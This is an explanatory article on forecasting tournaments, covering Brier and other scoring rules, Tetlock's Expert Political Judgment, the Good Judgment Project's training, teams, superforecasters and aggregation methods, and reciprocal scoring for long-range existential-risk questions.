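# Forecasting tournaments: Tetlock's scored competitions from Expert Political Judgment to AI

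## Scoring probability forecasts: the rules and Expert Political Judgment

A forecasting tournament is a competition in which many people answer the same questions about the future with probabilities, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now at the University of Pennsylvania, began running small tournaments in the 1980s. His first large study, of political and economic experts, took nearly twenty years and became the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Partly because of the book, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a much bigger tournament between 2011 and 2015, which Tetlock's team won. Since then, he and others have used tournaments to forecast threats to humanity and have entered AI systems as contestants.

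Tetlock's reason for scoring forecasts came from the Cold War. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock was struck by how much the analysts with the best credentials disagreed about how the conflict was going and what would come next. Events did not settle these disagreements. Tetlock (2015), in *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives foresaw where Mikhail Gorbachev would take the Soviet Union, yet nearly all of them had a compelling explanation afterwards. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (Tetlock, 2005), the opening chapter of his book, gives a later example. When American troops found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, some supporters of the invasion replied that the weapons would still turn up, others that they had been moved to Syria, and others that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been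 the right mistake to make.

### From a question to a score

Most public predictions are too vague to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on context. Tournament questions therefore have a deadline and a resolution rule, a written test for deciding the outcome. A question resolves when the organisers apply that rule. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give an example from the IARPA contest, in which forecasters had to predict whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or a confidence vote, or leave office in any other way before 1 January 2012. The last condition covers events such as a death or a coup, which would otherwise have led to a dispute over the outcome.

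Tetlock says such wording should pass a "clairvoyance test": someone who could see the whole future should be able to answer without asking what the question means. "Will Iran become a nuclear power?" fails this test. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored a stricter version, which counts a country only if it officially declares that it has nuclear weapons and there is evidence of at least one verifiable test explosion. Some readers will dislike that this excludes a state that keeps its bombs secret, but the rule is clear. The team acknowledges that some of its old questions failed the test, and it recoded disputed outcomes to see how much the results would change.

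The usual score is the one that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Then

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2,$$

which runs from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong). Mellers and colleagues work through a forecast of 90% on a yes-or-no event. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62, which is 81 times as large.

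Other researchers count only the "yes" side, $(p - o)^2$, which gives the same two results scores of 0.01 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no questions, scores on the 0 to 2 scale are double those on the 0 to 1 scale, and a reader who confuses the two can badly misread a score. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* uses 0.25 as the score of a forecaster with no information, because always saying 50% earns 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. On the 0 to 2 scale, 0.25 was the first-week average of the best group in the second year of the IARPA tournament.

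Why square the gap? Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. On the 0 to 1 scale, the score she should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Her report has no effect on the second term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so she gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this feature proper. If her belief is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 50% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. If the score were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, reporting 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 100% only 0.30, so forecasters who leaned either way would learn to exaggerate.

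This result is about expected scores, though, so a contestant who cares only about finishing first may still gamble on extreme numbers. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), the team that Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, paid its volunteers a flat fee regardless of accuracy, but it also put the top 10% of each group on leader boards.

The logarithmic and spherical rules are also proper, like the Brier score. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. The spherical rule penalizes extreme overconfidence less than the Brier score does. Mellers and colleagues found that their main results held under all three rules.

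Questions in the first two years of the IARPA contest stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise as often as they liked, so the GJP averaged each person's scores over days as well as over questions. For example, on a question that stays open for 100 days and ends in a yes, one forecaster might start at 60% and move to 95% after 20 days, while another makes the same move after 80. Their average scores on the 0 to 2 scale would be 0.068 and 0.257. If the organisers scored only final forecasts, the two would tie, although the first reached 95% two months earlier. Late forecasts are also easier. Among people who worked alone and without training in the first year, the average score fell from 0.44 in a question's first week to 0.31 in its last.

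Volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so anyone could have earned a good average by picking questions with nearly certain outcomes. Mellers and colleagues addressed this by standardising scores within each question, which usually means subtracting the question's average score from the forecaster's score and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 0.30 then counts as good on a question where most people scored 0.60, and 0.10 counts as poor where most scored 0.02.

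### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score reflects two different skills. Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast whether ten events will happen. Anna gives five of the events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one happens. Eight of her forecasts miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8, so on the 0 to 1 scale she averages (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Ben gives every event a 50% chance and scores 0.25.

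Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the events Anna gave an 80% chance happened, as did half of the events Ben gave a 50% chance. But only Anna discriminates, meaning she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Carla sorts the questions exactly as Anna does, but gives probabilities of 95% and 5%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score (0 to 1) |
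|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Ben (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Carla (95% or 5%) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability occurred. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall frequency, 50%. For these ten questions, the Brier score equals 0.25 plus calibration error minus discrimination. Carla knows as much as Anna but scores worse because she overstates what she knows. Anyone who knows how often a kind of event occurs can be well calibrated, as Ben is, by giving that frequency as the forecast every time.

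### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock scored his experts on both measures. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that the 284 experts all commented or advised on politics and the economy as part of their work. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years in their field. Most questions had three possible outcomes, and the expert spread ten points across them. For example, experts forecast whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They answered questions inside and outside their own fields, mostly about events one, three or five years away.

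Accounts of the study's size differ, with Tschoegl and Armstrong reporting 82,361 forecasts and Tetlock's later writings about 28,000 or 29,000. The two figures almost certainly describe the same data. An expert answering a question with three possible outcomes gives three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. The larger figure would then be the number of individual probabilities, and the smaller one the number of answers to questions.

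The average expert did slightly better than equal-chance guessing, which gives each of the three outcomes a third, but slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of whatever has been happening, according to the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock himself in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Formal statistical models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, did far better. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes a graph in the book that shows them well ahead of every human group. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock recalls that when they said they were 80% or 90% sure, they were often right only 60% or 70% of the time.

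Whether the experts did much better than non-experts depends on which non-experts are meant, and reviewers have muddled this. Tschoegl and Armstrong write that the experts barely beat "informed non-experts", if they beat them at all, while Collins writes that they did far better than unsophisticated forecasters. Both can be right, because they describe different groups. The informed non-experts were well-read professionals with doctorates forecasting outside their own fields, and specialists struggled to outperform them. The unsophisticated forecasters were Berkeley psychology undergraduates, who did much worse than the experts and worse than equal-chance guessing.

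Some knowledge of a subject seems to improve accuracy a good deal, while further knowledge seems to add very little. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's book as saying that returns to knowledge diminish "disconcertingly quickly", and that distinguished political scientists may read a new situation no better than attentive readers of the *New York Times*. The undergraduates' results are consistent with this, but they rule out the idea that knowing nothing is just as good.

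### Foxes, hedgehogs and fame

The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their years of experience, ideology or access to classified information. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place his experts on a spectrum from hedgehogs to foxes. He took the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed them from a line of Greek verse saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain as much as they can with one theory and often call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes borrow from many theories and doubt all of them somewhat. According to Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound, hedgehogs did much worse than equal-chance guessing, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule too, though not by much.

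Part of the difference between foxes and hedgehogs lay in how they handled surprise. Tetlock had asked experts in advance how likely an outcome would be if their view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much they should change their confidence in their view. Foxes made about 59% of the prescribed change and hedgehogs 19%, Collins reports, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. They argued that the event they predicted had nearly happened or still would, or that theirs had been the safer mistake. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defenses, but the gap between the groups remained.

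Foxes tend to assign too much total probability when a question is split into many scenarios, because they can find some merit in each one. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then asked again with the future split into scenarios involving separatist election wins, referendum results, and economic downturns. The second set of probabilities should have summed to 1, but summed to 1.58 on average and 2.09 among foxes. After the foxes scaled their probabilities back down to sum to 1, their accuracy had dropped to the hedgehogs' level.

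Hedgehogs also do much better when their forecasts are averaged. The average of all hedgehog forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all fox forecasts, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancel. Adrian Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, thinks this is why hedgehogs stay in business. His clients wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. Tschoegl and Armstrong sum up the clients' habits in a rule of thumb, which is to talk to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, then average the six forecasts.

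Television producers have less respectable reasons to prefer hedgehogs. Confident ideologues make for better debates than foxes, who keep qualifying their claims. Tetlock found that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight", a phrase Menand quotes. This correlation probably arises both because attention makes people overconfident and because confident people attract attention.

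### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

The book became famous for a blunter claim, that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The journalist Jonah Lehrer went further, writing that pundits picked the right answer out of three less than 33% of the time, so the chimpanzee would have beaten most of them. His account is hard to reconcile with Gardner and Tetlock's summary, in which the average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee.

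The image of a dart-throwing chimpanzee causes some of the confusion. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, call the chimpanzee a metaphor for a baseline. The baseline is a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability, and on a three-outcome question this always scores 0.67 on the 0 to 2 scale. A real chimpanzee that put 100% on whichever outcome its dart hit would average 1.33, which is twice as bad. Giving each outcome a one-third probability is a cautious strategy, and overconfident people easily score worse than it does.

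A guesser who always gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance is especially hard to beat on calibration. The closer the outcomes come to occurring equally often, the better calibrated the guesser will be, even if they know nothing. The same guesser scores zero on discrimination. According to an account that the blog Isegoria reposted, the experts did worse than equal thirds on calibration, the first of Tetlock's two scales. A forecaster can do worse on calibration and still tell likely events from unlikely ones better than chance, as Carla does.

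The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the comparison was unfair to experts. In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he cited the book's methods appendix, which says that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan argued that this test removed the questions on which experts agree and are right, so the study can show that experts are overconfident about disputed matters, but not that they are overconfident about the core of their subject. In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he added that Tetlock had helped the randomly guessing chimpanzee by sorting the answers into sensible categories. A guesser who had to choose among all conceivable growth rates, including a million per cent, would look ridiculous. Experts also did far better than undergraduates in the one major comparison with laymen, though Caplan thought a casual reader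 of the book could easily miss this.

This is a good objection to the comparison with chance. If Tetlock had added fifty questions on whether France would still be a democracy next year, the experts would have scored far better than a forecast of equal thirds. But so would a rule that predicts no change, and that rule was already slightly ahead of the experts. Collins similarly says that simple extrapolation is the proper baseline and that experts do poorly against it. Caplan's argument also does not explain why specialists gained so little from working in their own fields, where they should have had the most to add.

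In *Judging Judgment*, part of a *Critical Review* symposium on *Expert Political Judgment*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) doubted that anyone should have expected the experts to gain. Area experts train to accumulate facts about a place, and Tetlock chose his participants for that kind of knowledge over knowledge of theory and method. Bueno de Mesquita recommends game-theoretic modelling, which he says has outperformed expert judgment in published forecasts. He builds such models himself, but his account of what experts train for does not depend on them.

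When the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of his arguments had already been considered in the book or the 2010 symposium. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that Tetlock's study found experts struggled to beat outsiders, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They add that, contrary to the slogan, it did not find that experts' forecasts were no better than a chimpanzee's.

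They also reject the popular reading that the book showed accurate long-term political forecasting to be all but impossible, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman repeated when he introduced Tetlock's conversation on Edge. Accuracy did fall as forecasts looked further ahead, and Tetlock said in the same conversation that experts find it very hard to do much better than chance beyond about a year. But the book had no data that bore directly on forecasts more than five years out. A few 25-year questions resolved in 2022, and specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

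Another reason to be careful with the result is that the experts were filling in a survey, and many probably answered without much thought. Nobody could win or lose in public, because Tetlock had promised anonymity to professionals who were wary of taking part without it. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues accept that this matters, because the study recorded how experts typically forecast and Tetlock had not designed it to test how well anyone could do when trying hard. They keep the phrase "true tournament" for the contest that IARPA opened in 2011.

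## Choosing, training and combining forecasters: the IARPA tournament

IARPA wanted to know how accurate forecasts could become if researchers did all they could to improve them. In its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, five university-based groups competed on the same questions. IARPA chose the questions and judged every group by its Brier score, but each group could recruit forecasters and combine their answers as it liked. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project (GJP) made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions in four years, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

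The GJP also ran experiments on its own forecasters. Mellers and colleagues describe the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree and willing to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The GJP randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of training or none, and to one of four ways of working. Some forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some worked in teams, and 653 traded in a prediction market. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups cannot come from keener people choosing to join teams, for example.

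### Training and teams

The training took about 45 minutes at the start of the season. One version, scenario training, taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes did not sum to more than 100%. The other, probability training, taught them to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. To forecast whether a president would lose power within six months, for example, they would first look up how often presidents in that position had lost power in that length of time. They also learned to average the available polls, models and expert opinions, and to guard against overconfidence.

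Both versions helped in the first year, and probability training helped more, so the GJP kept only that one for the second. These are the second-year scores, on the 0 to 2 scale, for questions open at least a month:

| Group in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
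| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered scores by about 8% among people working alone. The gain was small, but it took little training to produce and lasted the whole season. It may be an underestimate, since some of the "untrained" people had taken scenario training the year before. The benefit is harder to see within teams, perhaps because teammates passed the same habits on to one another.

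It is less certain which part of the training mattered. The GJP asked trained forecasters to tag each forecast with the advice they had used. Kokotajlo reports that forecasts tagged "comparison classes", another name for reference classes, scored about a third better than those with the next-best tag. But forecasters can only use a reference class when a good one exists, and questions that have one may be easier.

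Teams made a bigger difference. They had up to 25 members in the first year and 15 in the second, and met only on a website, where they posted news articles, explained their forecasts and criticised each other's reasoning. In the second year, by a question's last week, untrained team members averaged 0.16, compared with 0.26 for untrained people working alone. Seeing the crowd's forecasts without any discussion also helped in the first year, but less, so the benefit of teams did not come only from copying the group's number. People who posted more comments also tended to be more accurate. But team members got extra instruction in giving constructive criticism and running a good team, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of working together.

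In these teams, the benefits of talking outweighed the risk that members would all follow the same mistaken colleague. Before the tournament, that risk was a reasonable argument for keeping forecasters apart, because independent people make independent errors, which cancel when their forecasts are averaged.

Forecasters using better methods can still score worse on a single question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams' scores on that question averaged 1.44, worse than the 1.31 average for untrained people working alone.

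### Superforecasters

After the first year, the GJP took the five best performers from each of its twelve experimental groups and put these 60 people, the first superforecasters, into five teams of 12. Their average score was 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster gets 0.25 by putting about 65% on the right answer and 0.07 by putting about 81% on it. Untrained people working alone had barely reached 0.25 by the last week.

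The GJP randomly assigned forecasters to training and to ordinary teams, but it picked superforecasters for their records and then gave them skilled teammates and a flattering title. Their scores therefore mix the effect of selection with the effects of the teammates and the title. Superforecasters also worked far harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in regular teams, and answering 95 questions each, against 61. They were also more likely to share news and question their teammates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. A cleaner test would have left a random half of the top scorers in ordinary teams.

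If the superforecasters had simply been lucky in their first year, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second, but as a group they did not. Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, gives a correlation of 0.65 between all forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and says that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. If 0.65 also held at the top of the rankings, selection alone would have preserved about two thirds of the superforecasters' lead. They kept all of it, and the elite teams and extra effort probably account for the rest. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), a paper by Mellers's team, likewise concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

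*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports lower persistence, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's leaderboard ranks in successive later seasons. The leaderboards gave people a typical score for any question they skipped, which may have blurred real differences between them. Atanasov and Himmelstein also took 515 people who worked alone and split each person's questions at random into two halves. Accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other. These people had no teammates to lift their scores, so the correlation evidently reflects a good deal of individual skill, or at least steady individual effort.

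### What good forecasters are like and what they do

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues looked for the sources of that skill among 743 people who took part in both years, excluding the superforecasters. The table gives correlations with accuracy, their signs reversed so that a higher number means a better forecaster.

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
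|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Score on a pattern-recognition test of intelligence | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 |

Foxes clearly outperformed hedgehogs in *Expert Political Judgment*, but here the difference was too small to be statistically significant. That may be because the GJP measured fox or hedgehog style with a single self-rating question. The intelligence figure probably understates how much intelligence matters in the general population, since nearly all of these volunteers were bright and a correlation shrinks when people differ little. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that forecasters' confidence in their own expertise had a correlation of 0.00 with their accuracy.

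Frequent updating is the strongest predictor of accuracy, and frequent updaters gained their advantage by keeping up with the news. When Mellers, Stone and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters did no better than similar people. Even forecasts of 100% may need revising, since those made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people who revised their forecasts in small steps were more accurate than those who made large jumps.

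Ville Satopää and colleagues concluded in 2021 that superforecasters' advantage comes more from reducing noise than from correcting bias or extracting more information. Noise here means scatter in a person's forecasts that is unrelated to what will happen.

### Combining the forecasts

A research group with hundreds of forecasts on a question has to submit one number. The GJP tried many rules for combining them, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe the one that did best in each of the four years.

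It began by giving each forecast a weight. People with better records or more effort behind them counted for more, and old forecasts counted for less, since somebody who entered 60% two months ago and never came back has missed everything since. The rule then took a weighted average of the forecasts, working with the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead of the probabilities themselves. Finally it extremized this average, which usually means moving it away from 50%:

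$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

With $a = 1$, the average stays the same. With $a = 2$, an average of 70% becomes about 84%, and an average of 30% becomes about 16%. The GJP estimated $a$ from its data.

A crowd's average forecast tends to be too close to 50% because each forecaster lacks information that others have. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each learns a different, independent fact that justifies moving to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, get 49 to 9, and forecast 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, but extremizing it with $a = 2$ gives the same odds of 49 to 9.

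Now suppose that both forecasters had read the same article. They have only one fact between them, so 70% is already correct and extremizing to 84% overshoots. Either error, reporting 70% when 84% is right or 84% when 70% is right, adds about 0.02 to the expected score on the 0 to 1 scale.

The best value of $a$ therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. A crowd of strangers needs more extremizing than a team whose members have spent weeks sharing articles. Kokotajlo reports that the GJP adjusted for this, and that its algorithm helped ordinary forecasters most and superforecasters little. He also quotes an unnamed expert who thought extremizing succeeded in the tournament by luck, because the method should bring small gains on most questions and large losses on a few. Four years of success make luck a less likely explanation, but a value of $a$ that suits one crowd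 could easily make another crowd's forecasts less accurate.

### Markets against polls

A prediction market combines forecasts without any of these formulas. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays 100 points and trades at 70 implies a probability of about 70%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and those who are more confident can bet more.

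In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 GJP participants to prediction markets or to polls, in which people simply state probabilities, and compared the results on 261 events. Market prices beat the simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the market after the researchers weighted forecasts by past accuracy, discounted old ones and recalibrated the result. The polls' lead was clearest early in long questions. Superforecasters cannot explain the polls' win, because the experiment left them out, as Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes.

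A market price thus summarizes forecasts better than a plain average does, but not as well as a well-built average. It also doesn't reflect everything its traders know. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that market prices combined with people's stated beliefs were more accurate than prices alone.

### How large was the GJP's lead?

According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, the GJP won so decisively in the first two years that IARPA dropped the other groups. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's methods, report that its Brier scores were 35% to 72% lower than those of its four rivals. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report scores up to 60% lower than those of a control forecast, the simple average of ordinary forecasters, while Kokotajlo, citing *Superforecasting*, puts that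 reduction at more than 60%.

The margins measure the combined effect of training, teams, selection and the algorithm, so they cannot show how much each part contributed. One superforecaster, Doug Lorch, came close to matching that combined effect on his own. In the second year he scored 0.14 on the 0 to 2 scale, where even odds on every outcome would have scored 0.53. Kokotajlo notes that this was also more than 60% better than the control group. Luck probably helped Lorch, though, since he was the best of many contestants.

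### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The tournament's most famous result is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. The columnist David Ignatius made the figure public in November 2013, writing in the *Washington Post* that the "top forecasters" had outperformed the average analyst by that much. Penn Today later gave the same figure for the superforecasters' combined forecasts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say they do not know what data Ignatius saw.

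The usual evidence for the claim is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared the GJP with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market for analysts, on 139 questions from the 2013–2014 season. The GJP's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. But that method, an algorithm called "all surveys logit", combined weighted and extremized forecasts from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. The superforecasters did not have a market of their own until the following year, and Goldstein's team did not test them separately.

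Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, point out that the two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts used a market, apparently with little trading, while the GJP used its best algorithm. In a more even comparison from the same paper, GJP volunteers who traded in a market did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% is therefore probably due to the algorithm, and nobody knows how the analysts would have scored if the GJP had polled them and processed their answers in the same way. Goldstein's team picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, but this matters little because several of the GJP's other methods came within 2% of it.

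Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts' market, and that their company's website added to the confusion. They compare the two indirectly instead. In the fourth year, superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the "all surveys logit" method, which had beaten the analysts the year before. This makes it plausible that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market, but the comparison combines results from different years and questions, and finding no significant difference between two methods does not prove that they are equally good.

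Even the more modest result is surprising, because volunteers who read newspapers matched professionals who could read intercepted messages. One explanation is that secrets add little on questions like these, and another is that the market had too little trading to reflect what the analysts knew. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner found that reading intelligence reports did not, on average, make analysts' own forecasts more accurate, which suggests that official analysis may not help much.

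The analysts in the market were also an atypical sample, because they chose to take part. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) warns that such volunteers may be better forecasters than their colleagues. But some may have been forecasting outside their expertise. A commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review gave the example of a specialist on the Horn of Africa betting on the price of the rouble.

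For that reason, the result is weak evidence on whether skilled generalists beat domain experts on the experts' own subjects. Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that test this. In the one they rate best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of another study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

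## Questions that resolve too late to score: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The IARPA questions usually resolved within a few months, so forecasters soon learned how well they had done. The questions were also moderately hard. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the question writers looked for events that seemed to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. By contrast, a question such as whether some disaster will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 may take decades to resolve, and most forecasters think the event unlikely. If the question is about human extinction and the extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

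Even if organisers waited until 2100 to score one such question, they would learn little from it. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 6%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores on the 0 to 1 scale will be 0.0001 and 0.0036, a gap so small that adding one election question could easily reverse their ranking.

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, argued with colleagues that tournaments are the wrong tool for rare disasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that IARPA had never meant them for that purpose, but they conceded that nobody had tested whether superforecasters' skill extends to such events. They also argued that probabilities are hard to avoid, because a government cannot prepare fully for every conceivable disaster. It has to judge which are more likely, and may as well try to do so accurately.

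### Substitutes for an outcome

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed several ways to score forecasters before the outcome is known. One is to ask about short-run indicators, which are events that will resolve soon and should change people's forecasts on the distant question. In their example, forecasters give a 45% chance to world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 if AI scores above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and a 10% chance if it does not. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series would be a useless indicator because it makes no difference to the growth forecast.

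To compare indicators, the paper defines an evidence ratio. For an indicator $A$ and a later outcome $X$, it is

$$\frac{|\bar p(X \mid A) - \bar p(X \mid \text{not } A)|}{\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_A + s_{\text{not } A})},$$

where $\bar p$ is the forecasters' average probability, $s$ is the standard deviation of their forecasts in each case, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant. The ratio is high when the indicator would move the average a long way and forecasters would agree on where it should move. But it measures only what forecasters believe about the link between the two events, and they may all be wrong about it.

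The paper also proposes rewarding explanations that improve other people's forecasts. If an argument moves a reader from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the reader's Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.16 and the writer earns 0.20. If the event does not happen, the writer loses 0.20. This scoring rule discourages people from winning arguments with rhetoric, but it works only for questions that resolve.

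### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*, evaluates forecasts without using the outcome. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that work independently. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organisers pay more to those who come closer to it. They can score the forecasts within days, even for a question about 2100.

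Forecasters could try to match each other's answers without thinking about the question. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They might all say zero to save effort, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious research. Once they settle on any of these answers, none of them gains by changing their own answer alone.

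Now suppose everyone knows that one of the three always does the research. If careful research leads everyone to the same answer, the other two can match her answer only by doing the research too. Honest effort is then the only stable strategy. The method therefore depends on recruiting people with a reputation for hard work and accuracy.

The paper also gives a more general model. A forecaster cares to degree $\alpha$ about being close to the truth $\theta$, and the prize makes her care to degree $\pi$ about being close to the others' average $\bar f$. After her research she holds some evidence $s$, and her best report is

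$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta \mid s] + \pi\,E[\bar f \mid s]}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

Her evidence is her best guide to the truth, and also to the others' average if they have done similar research and report honestly. Both expectations then equal $s$, so she reports what she believes. A larger prize gives her more reason to research carefully, because better evidence brings her estimate closer to theirs as well as to the truth.

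The model assumes that everyone's evidence is correct on average. If all the forecasters rely on the same flawed study, their evidence is off by the same amount, so both groups report the same wrong number and score well. Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between groups "may reflect shared misconceptions". A forecaster who spots the mistake may even score worse by correcting it. If she believes the risk is 2% but expects the other group's median to be 6%, she has a better chance of winning the prize if she says 6%.

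The 2021 paper proposes choosing forecasters with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. But those records come from short-run questions, and the organisers cannot check whether the same people are also unbiased about 2100. The paper has more reliable remedies for other problems. For example, it proposes hiding team membership so that friends on opposite teams cannot collude.

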